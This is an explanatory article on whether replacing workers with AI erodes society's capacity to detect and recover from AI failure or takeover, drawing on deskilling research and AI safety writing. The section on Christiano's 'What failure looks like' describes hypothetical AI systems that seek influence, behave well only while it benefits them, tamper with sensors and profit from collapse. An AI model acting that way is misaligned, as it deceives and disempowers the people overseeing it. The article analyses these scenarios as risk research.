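# Whether replacing human workers with AI weakens society's ability to respond to AI failure or takeover

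## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

Companies and governments are handing a growing share of work to artificial intelligence (AI). Most public debate about this concerns jobs and wages, but some researchers worry that replacing workers may also make it harder for society to respond if its AI systems fail badly or act against human interests. They argue that the people who do a job also notice when it goes wrong, stop it and put things right. Others reply that institutions, backup arrangements and AI itself can do this as well as people did, or better. The dispute draws on research into automation and human skill, the engineering of power grids and other essential services, and AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

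Margaret Mitchell, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, argued in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) that people who do not practise a skill lose it and then rely on the systems that took it over. When something breaks, she said, "There's no human you can point to who can fix it." The systems would have to repair themselves, and perhaps they could not. Her argument combines claims about skill, reliance and whether AI can repair AI. Each could be true without the others, so the terms need careful definition.

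### Replacement, assistance, dependence and response capacity

Operators in a power grid's control room balance supply and demand from minute to minute and reroute power when a line fails. Suppose the grid company installs an AI system that forecasts demand and recommends which lines to switch. The operators compare each recommendation with their own judgement and do the switching. This is *assistance*, in which a person still does the task with AI help. Some years later, the system does the switching itself and the company moves the operators to other work. This is *replacement*, in which AI does the task and no person regularly does it.

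AI replaces people when it takes over their tasks, even if they keep their job titles. Between the two stages there will probably be a long period in which one operator sits at the desk and approves each plan. If that operator has not drawn up a switching plan for three years, AI has already replaced people in planning. CBS News reports the fear that AI users in general will become thoughtless "approvers" of this kind.

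*Dependence* is how much society or a company loses, and for how long, if someone withdraws the AI system. In the first control room, a night without the software reduces efficiency somewhat. In the second, it could mean blackouts until the company finds and retrains enough operators. Dependence tends to rise with replacement, but either can occur without the other. Operators who have always worked with the forecast may be unable to run the grid without it, even though nobody has replaced them. A company that has replaced its operators may depend on AI very little if it keeps a simple rule-based controller and tests it every month. Such a controller is a *fallback*, a prepared way to keep a service running when its normal system is unavailable.

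*Response capacity* is society's ability to detect, contain and recover from harm caused by AI. In the grid example, someone has to notice that the readings look wrong, someone needs the authority and the means to disconnect the system, and crews have to restore power afterwards. *Deskilling* reduces this capacity. It happens when people lose skills they no longer practise, or never learn them. Some of the loss is *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up on the job and do not write down, such as which circuit breaker sticks in cold weather. AI can also add to response capacity, for instance by spotting a fault that a tired operator would miss. The question is therefore whether the losses outweigh the gains.

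### Failure, takeover and loss of control

*AI failure* means large-scale harm from AI systems that malfunction or pursue the wrong goal, without an attempt to hold power. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control over society's main resources and decisions, and people cannot take it back. Anyone who designs a fallback has to know which of these it is for. If the grid software misreads demand in a freak heatwave and cuts off the wrong cities, the rule-based controller helps because the faulty software does not react when engineers switch to the controller. A system working against the engineers could corrupt the controller beforehand, send false readings to the control room, or wait for a week when the spare crew was away. Passing every test against random faults is therefore little evidence that a fallback would work against an opponent. A takeover also requires capabilities and aims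 that may never occur together in one system. A malfunction requires neither, so even good evidence against takeover would not remove the worry about failure.

*Loss of control*, which overlaps with both, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that official definitions differ on how severe it must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers a coding agent that wiped a company's database against instructions. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the database case.

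Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 described their outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. The researchers sorted those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and proposed three degrees.

| Degree | Meaning | Concrete scenarios found |
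|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain; damage below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage; containment is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.

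Response capacity matters most for bounded loss of control, where the outcome still depends on what people can do, but the scheme gives little help in measuring it. The researchers used one estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely gave enough detail about the latter. Their chart therefore cannot show a harm that is severe but quickly stopped, or one that starts small but that people fail to stop. They also left human disempowerment out of scope, so a takeover that kept people alive and comfortable has no obvious place in the table.

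Their account of how danger builds up is more important for the question of replacement. Stix and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more capable, companies and states gain more from using them in complex, high-stakes settings and giving them wider access and more authority. Organisations that start out cautious come under pressure from less cautious rivals. Eventually society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could obtain, enough access, authority and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger may be misalignment, meaning that the system's goals depart from what people intended, or a "pure malfunction" with no wrong goal behind it. They give a harmless example of such a malfunction, in which older language models were asked about one very rare string of characters and explained the word "distribute"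 instead.

The claim about incentives is plausible, and CBS News illustrates it with an invented hammer factory whose owner does not want to lay anyone off. A competitor buys robots, customers choose the cheaper hammers, and the owner has to automate too or close. The next step in the Apollo argument is weaker. Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that the probability of a trigger is zero. If that probability is *p* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one trigger in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This approaches certainty as *n* grows, but with *p* at 0.1% it is only about 10% after a century. If safeguards improve, so that *p* falls quickly enough from year to year, the chance of a trigger can stay well below certainty indefinitely. The size of *p* therefore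 matters a good deal, as does what people can still do after a trigger.

### From Forster to Christiano

The worry is much older than AI. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes a treatise against machines that discusses dependence on steam power. According to the treatise, suddenly losing steam would cause a "general break-up", as though the population had doubled with no extra food. People would not simply return to their condition before steam, because the population had grown by relying on it. It is therefore little comfort that people once managed without a technology, since their society was then arranged to work without it.

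In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in single rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, medicine and conversation, and a Mending Apparatus repairs the Machine. When the Mending Apparatus starts to fail, people put up with the early defects. By the time the air is foul and the light is too dim to read by, nobody knows how to make repairs. The authorities have already taken away the respirators people needed to visit the surface, removing their only fallback.

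E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" contains much of the later argument, including the possibility that the system meant to make repairs also breaks down, though it is not evidence about real systems. The Machine isn't trying to harm or control anyone, so the story is about failure rather than takeover. A few people living on the surface survive to rebuild.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), added the possibility that AI systems work against people. His post *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes two routes to disaster. In the first, society hands its decisions to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to control what happens. In the second, some AI systems come to seek influence, since systems that try to gain power and numbers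 tend to end up with more of both. These systems behave well as long as it benefits them. Meanwhile, society automates so much that it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate, because they may gain more from a collapse than from the existing order.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that the wording of Christiano's post obscured the role of force. He argued that by that stage every effective army would be robotic, and even a united humanity could not fight back. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example, and stood by his description of commanders whose orders are ignored. He also expected failure to come earlier than Shulman's scenario implies, soon after it becomes possible, because there are easier ways for people to lose than in a straightforward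 war. If he is right, the loss of response capacity starts to matter well before machines do all the work.

### The argument as premises

Drawn together, the case against replacement has six premises.

1. Replacement erodes human skill. People who stop doing a task get worse at it, and newcomers never learn it.
2. This weakens detection. Fewer people are close enough to the work, or understand it well enough, to notice that an AI system is failing or deceiving them.
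3. Dependence makes containment costlier. Switching off the AI also switches off the service it runs, so the people in charge hesitate.
4. AI stops needing human cooperation. While AI systems need people to run power stations and repair machines, people can refuse; as machines take over that work, refusal loses its force.
5. Recovery slows. After the AI has stopped, too few people know how to run things by hand, and the tools for doing so may have gone.
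6. Neither AI nor institutions make up the loss.

If these hold, replacement lowers society's response capacity.

Premises 2 to 5 describe separate ways of losing response capacity, so the conclusion can still hold if one or two of them are false. It cannot hold if premise 6 is false, because the conclusion is about the net effect. Premise 4 differs from the others because it does not depend on skill. Even perfectly trained workers have no labour to withhold if they have no jobs. This premise applies mainly to takeover, because people cannot bargain with broken software. It is close to the theory of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence although no AI system sets out to take it.

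On premise 2, Christiano agreed with an audience member at his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people have a better chance of understanding an AI system when there are fewer such systems and more human labour goes into each deployment. He described this as one of several factors that affect the risk, and said that almost any of them could be absent and some risk would remain. On this account, keeping people at work would help but would not remove the risk.

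The harm also varies in size. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, lists human "enfeeblement" through overdependence among the systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. It distinguishes catastrophic harm, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, from existential harm, which allows no recovery. Premise 5 could be true in the sense that recovery takes two years instead of two months, which would be terrible but far from permanent.

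Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this kind of separation in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They require separate evidence for an initial failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the loss of any means of recovery. They express the problem of control as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*), where *C*_AI(*t*) is what AI systems can do at time *t* and *C*_control(*t*) is society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand and can't be used for calculation. They treat recovery separately from the gap, but add that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both control and recovery. At the grid company, one round of dismissals could therefore damage detection, containment and restoration together, because the same forty people did all three.

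### The opposing case

Societies have given up skills throughout history and mostly become safer. Hardly anyone in a rich country could grow enough food to live on or repair the pump that supplies their tap water, yet hunger and waterborne disease are rarer there than when many people could. A modest number of specialists, with spare parts and a plan, protects everyone else. Societies may still be able to pay that many specialists even when AI does nearly all the routine work, in which case premise 1 could be true of most people but matter very little.

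People are also an imperfect safeguard. Operators get tired, overlook alarms and make mistakes, whereas software can check every reading, and one AI system can check another. Keeping people at a task to watch for failures may cause more accidents than it prevents. If hostile AI systems act within seconds, a society that requires human action at every step could respond too slowly and be more vulnerable as a result.

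Sienicki and Sienicki, who take extreme risks seriously, say that handing work to AI does not by itself show that people have lost power, because they may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the AI and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A grid company, for example, can buy software from two suppliers, introduce it region by region and keep the legal right to remove it. On this view, dependence results from choices about design and contracts, which regulators can influence without forbidding companies to replace workers with AI.

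The strongest reply to premise 6 comes from people who helped to formulate the worry. In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome, people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they fail, he expected that they would typically solve enough of the problem to avoid the most overt failures for a long time, and would build AI systems that help defend them from other AI systems. He thought this was radically easier than full alignment. For example, a plan to tamper with the sensors people rely on usually has intermediate stages, and a weaker AI could recognise the signs. Shulman went further, arguing that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage already done. The AI systems that had replaced human workers would then do the repairs.

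Two researchers made these forecasts in 2019, and neither offered a test of them. Shulman wrote that if people have lost the power to reverse things, the result is near-total loss of control over the future. So the two sides may agree about what happens to a society without that power. They disagree about whether replacing workers with AI removes that power before trustworthy AI arrives, and about whether the AI meant to help would fail for the same reasons as the AI it guards against.

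### How far replacement has gone by late 2026

The available figures measure use of AI, and they differ widely between the economy as a whole and the companies that build it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a US Census question that did not change over that period. Large companies are further along. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

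The numbers are much higher at the AI laboratories. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second is based on ratings made by its own models. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026).

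None of this shows how much replacement has occurred. A firm counts as a user of AI whether it has closed a department or given one accountant a chatbot. The code figure is better evidence, because writing code is a specific task and Claude now does most of it at Anthropic. But people still write some of the rest, and they supervise the work that Claude leads. By the definition above this is partial replacement at most, though an engineer who used to write code all day and now mainly reviews it gets less practice. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, which is relevant to who will learn such work.

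A direct measure would record, for each task, how many people did it without AI in the past month and how long the organisation could carry on if its AI systems were unavailable. AI adoption figures, used as a substitute, can overstate replacement because they include firms where AI only assists workers. They can also understate it, since a firm that uses no AI may buy its payroll, software or electricity from a supplier that has replaced its own staff.

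## How people and organisations lose the ability to do automated work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an article about factories and aircraft, contains the best-known form of the argument that automation erodes skill. It considers plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move the plant's output to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years watching the computer may be a beginner again. The operator also takes over when the process is probably already malfunctioning and requires someone more skilled than average.

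Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Without such practice, they forget classroom theory. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, who had skills that later generations would not have. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

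Bainbridge's article describes how people get worse at tasks they no longer practise, and how newcomers never learn them. She was reasoning from a handful of studies and did not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Organisations can also lose ability when staff leave and take tacit knowledge with them, or when engineers remove the manual controls that a person would need. Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others. An operator who is out of practice may need a few weeks to regain the skill, whereas a company that has scrapped its control panel has to have another one built.

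### Skills that fade without practice

Airline pilots have faced this problem for decades, because autopilots normally do most of the flying. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Testers sat behind the pilots, varied the level of automation, introduced faults and graded their performance, according to Inside Science.

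According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well when flying by hand, including those who said they seldom practised. They had become less proficient at some mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner's explanation was that people rarely forget hand-eye skills, like tying shoes, once they have learned them well, whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and think about the situation.

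Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) disagree about hand-flying in *Flying the needles: flight deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots*. Casner's sample was also small and very experienced. The seven captains and nine first officers had flown an average of 17,844 hours each, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The results may therefore not apply to pilots who have relied on automation since their first job. Still, the loss of mental skills is the more worrying result, because much of the difficulty in responding to an AI failure is working out what is happening and what to do.

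The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths at the end of 2021. The system ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare how doctors performed without it in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

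Before the introduction of AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, the rate in 648 unassisted examinations was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

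But the patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from the waiting list, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But their data also suggest that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, lower than their unassisted rate a few months earlier. That difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, lost skill would be an odd explanation for it, unless the doctors had become less careful in general.

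The fall was also larger among the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 men (from 25.2% to 22.4%). Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, and the researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

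Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal, and measured the share that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was no better than their rate before AI.

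Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to find adenomas but may have paid less attention on days without AI, and they might have recovered after a period of working without it. Practice would reverse a temporary effect, but it would still matter in a sudden outage. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. It did not count small polyps, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

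Doctors examined every patient throughout both studies, so neither involved replacement. For skills that people stop using altogether, the best evidence is older and does not concern AI. *Factors that influence skill decay and retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled earlier experiments and found that after more than a year without practice, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower than at the end of training. Someone who had been average would then do worse than about nine in ten newly trained people. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, which fits what Casner found.

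### Newcomers who never learn

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when people learn with AI from the start in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The experiment ran in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

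An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than the textbook group, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than the textbook group. GPT Tutor removed nearly all of this harm but seems to have added no benefit. Its pupils had more than doubled the textbook group's score in practice but scored roughly the same in the exam, so good results with AI were a poor guide to how much pupils had learned.

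Working adults can show the same pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar programming library. The half given an AI assistant finished slightly sooner, though the difference could be due to chance. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other half. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need if AI-written software failed. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code. The trial covered a single session, so it cannot show whether those who learned less would have caught up later.

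In colonoscopy, learning with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with and without AI, and concluded that training with AI improved their later work. They studied only six people, so the result could easily be due to chance. But there is a plausible reason for the difference from the Turkish school. When a chatbot supplies the answer, the pupil has nothing to practise. Software that draws a box around a growth shows the trainee what to look for, but the trainee still has to steer the camera and decide what to remove.

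If employers stop hiring beginners, those beginners will have nowhere to learn, however good the tutoring could have been. The main evidence that this may be happening is a 19% employment gap among young workers in exposed jobs, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in the August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study. They found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

Remote work is another possible cause. Jobs that are highly exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, and many of them moved into people's homes after 2020. Beginners learn much by sitting next to someone experienced, so firms that work remotely may have decided that beginners were not worth hiring. Comparing equally exposed jobs that do and do not allow remote work would help separate the two explanations. If the gap is just as wide in jobs done in the office, remote work cannot be the main cause. Fewer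 young people are learning these jobs in either case, but the cause matters for the remedy, because limits on AI would do little for trainees whom employers turned away over remote work.

RAND, an American research institute, adds that forecasts about AI can reduce the number of trainees before AI can do the work. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, advice that RAND considers premature a decade later. Students who believe such a forecast will not spend years on the training, and governments may stop paying for it, which could leave society short of workers whom AI cannot yet replace.

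### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

Many government systems still run on COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that introductory courses rarely teach. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states called COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. RAND treats this as a warning about what happens when too few new people learn a critical skill.

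The historian Mar Hicks disputed that diagnosis in *Built to Last* (2020). In New Jersey, whose governor had appealed for COBOL volunteers, the problem was the newer website where people filed their claims, while the old COBOL programs behind it kept working. Hicks blamed years of cuts to the staff who maintained such systems. RAND and Hicks agree that the states had too few people who understood their own software, but only RAND blames the age of the language. The episode was also a partial success, because retired programmers were still available, which may not be true in another thirty years.

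Fogbank is a more serious case. It is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States stopped producing it around 1990 and needed it again about a decade later to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had left. RAND describes what is evidently the same episode, without naming the material, and says that rebuilding the capability took substantial investment.

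According to an account that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in the same year, engineers reconstructed the old process, but the product still came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the material depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and that modern purification was removing it. The workers of the 1980s had not known this, so keeping them on the payroll would have helped less than people usually assume. Continued production would have helped more, because staff who were still making the material when the purification method changed would have seen the next batch fail and known to check the new method.

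Both cases are evidence of how organisations lose knowledge when people stop doing a job, whatever the reason, but neither involved AI or a machine taking over anyone's task. In the Fogbank case, written records and interviews could have preserved only part of what the production line depended on.

### Controls that engineers remove

Even skilled people can take over from an automated system only if it has manual controls. Once a company trusts its automation, it has reasons to remove those controls, because they take up space, need maintenance and allow people to interfere. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. A manager in that position might well decide that the plant would run better without manual control. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has built cars with no steering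 wheel or pedals, so even an excellent driver could not take one over.

Operators who have practised only with computer-generated displays may also not know what to do if those displays fail in an emergency. Bainbridge therefore supported a proposal to show the most important readings on directly wired instruments and leave the finer detail to software. Similarly, if the grid company from the earlier example replaces hand-operated switches with ones that accept commands only from the AI system, its crews can't restore power by hand after a cyberattack, however well trained they are.

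The loss of controls makes the loss of skills worse, because people cannot practise on equipment that is no longer there. However, the loss of controls is easier for regulators to catch. Skills fade without anyone noticing, but a company has to decide to remove a control panel, and a regulator can ask about that decision before the work begins.

### A model of irreversible dependence

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to turn the erosion of skill into a forecast. Their model follows two quantities that range from 0 to 1. *H* is human capability, and *D* is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The first equation describes how capability changes:

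d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first half of the right-hand side is learning, at a speed set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do, which is why (1 − *D*) appears. They learn faster when they already know something, and more slowly as they approach mastery. ε, normally 0.01, represents what training can do for people who have no skill. The second half is forgetting, which occurs at a rate β and grows with delegation.

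The second equation describes how people come to delegate:

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

Here *K* is the capability of the AI. When *K* is higher than *H*, people hand over more work, and γ sets how readily they do so. They also copy the people around them, whose average level of delegation is *D̄*, and δ is the strength of that social pressure. The equations produce a feedback loop in which delegation lowers human capability, making the AI look better by comparison and leading to more delegation. For *K* below 1 there are two stable outcomes, one with full human capability and no delegation, and the other with no human capability and complete delegation.

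Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation and with the AI unavailable in 5% of the steps. When *K* was below 0.80, human capability stayed above 0.80. Capability ended at 0.594 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.162 when *K* was 0.90, and at 0.045 when *K* was 0.95. They place the critical threshold, *K*\*, near 0.85. They estimated *K* for real systems by dividing AI scores on professional tests by expert human scores. By this measure, AI has already passed the threshold, with GPT-4 at 0.86 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in 2025.

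The figure of 0.85 depends heavily on how the simulation is set up. Without random variation, the outcome with full human capability remains stable for every *K* below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to chance fluctuations, which make some people dependent early. But every simulated person also starts with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is more capable than they are from the first step. If people instead start at 0.95 and delegate only 2% of their tasks, and there is no random variation, their capability stays close to 1 for every *K* below 1. When the researchers varied five other settings, *K*\* ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92, but they did not vary the starting point. A more skilled population might therefore have a higher threshold.

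Their claim of irreversibility has a more basic problem. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. At zero capability, they note, skill grows at a rate of only αε, so they put the recovery time at about 1/(αε). With α at 0.05 and ε at 0.01 that comes to 2,000 time units, which their supplement gives as the time needed to reach half capability. But growth is that slow only at the very beginning, because each bit of regained skill speeds up further learning. If delegation stays at zero, the first equation has an exact solution for the time it takes to climb from nothing to a capability of *H*:

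*t* = ln[(*H* + ε) / (ε(1 − *H*))] / (α(1 + ε))

For half capability, this works out at about 4.6/α, or 92 time units when α is 0.05. The supplement's figure is more than twenty times too high according to the model's equation. The main text's figure of 77.8 units is much closer, and it matches the formula if people start at 1% capability instead of zero.

The estimate of "centuries" can come only from the value of α. Park and colleagues fitted their model to maths scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. This gave α = 0.013 a year, so reaching half capability (0.5 on the model's scale) would take about 350 years, or anywhere from 120 to 570 given the uncertainty in α. But the fitted α describes how slowly national averages change, which is weak evidence of how fast people can learn. The average 15-year-old in rich countries stood at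 0.64 in 2003 after about ten years at school, whereas the model, taken literally, implies that a country that knew no mathematics would need centuries of schooling to reach 0.5.

The same fit also contradicts the sentence about a decade. The fitted β is 0.004 a year, so ten years of complete delegation would lower capability by about 4%. Starting from 0.64, a society could make up that loss with about eight years of practice.

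The model's fit is less impressive than it looks. Park and colleagues report that it explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores with only three parameters. They compare it with two alternatives on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better, and their model gets 521, against 541 and 547 for the alternatives. But the count of three parameters leaves out 15 starting values, one for each country. The equation needs these because countries such as Finland and Indonesia began with very different results. Including them would add about 69 points and make the model the worst of the three. The fit also uses internet access as a proxy for delegation, but having internet access is very different from having a machine do one's maths.

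Park and colleagues accept that the PISA data cannot show that technology caused the falling scores. They set the forgetting rates for medicine, education, navigation and aviation from one published figure each, and acknowledge that fitting one number to one result does not test the model. The medical figure comes from Budzyń's study, and the Norwegian trial would have given a rate much closer to zero. Most importantly, they say that current evidence supports the rates of decay but not the existence of two stable outcomes or the threshold *K*\*, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

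They also simulated a rule that makes people do some of their tasks without AI, with *K* at 0.9:

| Share of tasks without AI | Final human capability |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper's headline result, that 20% practice preserves 92% more capability, is correct as a comparison of 0.305 with 0.159. But people began at about 0.8, so even with this practice they lost more than 60% of their capability. Park and colleagues treat 0.5 as the threshold for resilience, and only the 40% rule, two days in every five, left people above it. AI breakdowns had a similar effect to required practice, because they forced people to do the work themselves. When the AI was unavailable in a quarter of all time steps, capability ended at 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it never failed.

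Practice almost certainly preserves skill, and Bainbridge had already suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. The model does not give a reliable figure for the length of that period. Its more useful result is that recovery time falls from 77.8 units to 28 when ε, the capacity to relearn from almost nothing, rises from 0.01 to 0.25. Park and colleagues conclude that training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships deserve protection, and this advice is sound even though the claim about centuries is not.

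### Skills that nobody misses

One objection is that most people can safely lose a skill, whether it is growing food or doing long division. Most adults now use a pocket calculator instead of doing long division by hand, and few of them regret it.

Losing a skill is usually harmless if its replacement rarely fails everywhere at once, if enough other people still have the skill, or if there is time to relearn it after a failure. Calculators easily meet the first condition because they are millions of separate devices, and someone whose calculator breaks can borrow another. AI services may not meet it, because many organisations rent the same few models from a few companies. This creates a risk of *common-cause failure*, in which several systems fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or an attacker.

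Park and colleagues instead emphasise the range of tasks that AI could take over. They estimate that calculators took over about 1% of mental tasks, and assume that AI could take over more than 80% by 2030. They also tested the idea that people who give up one skill will get better at another. In a version of the model with two skills, total capability rose modestly when people spent all the time they had saved on the second skill, but the gain disappeared once AI became good at both. These results depend on the same equations as the rest of the model, so they illustrate the argument but add no evidence for it.

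The objection holds for most skills. RAND warns that every profession will be tempted to call itself indispensable, and proposes starting from the 55 "National Critical Functions" that the US government already lists. These functions depend on particular workers, such as grid dispatchers, water-treatment operators and emergency clinicians. RAND would keep a reserve of such workers in training, but does not propose preserving skills such as long division.

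For those jobs, it is not very reassuring that nobody has missed the skill so far. The pilots in Casner's study had become worse at keeping track of their position, but they would have had no reason to notice on an ordinary flight, because the map display was working.

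## Noticing that AI systems are failing or acting against people

Before anyone can stop a failing AI system, a person has to see that something is odd, understand what it means, work out the cause, and convince someone with the authority to act. In the grid company's control room, an operator might see power flowing the wrong way along a line and realise that neither the weather nor a repair explains it. She then has to trace it to the switching software, rather than to a broken sensor or a hacker, and persuade the shift manager to disconnect the software.

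Failure at any one step lets the problem continue. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, all four succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). An alarm that never missed an anomaly would raise this to 51%. Organisations often get more than one chance, because faults recur and several people may spot them, but better alarms can still help less than expected.

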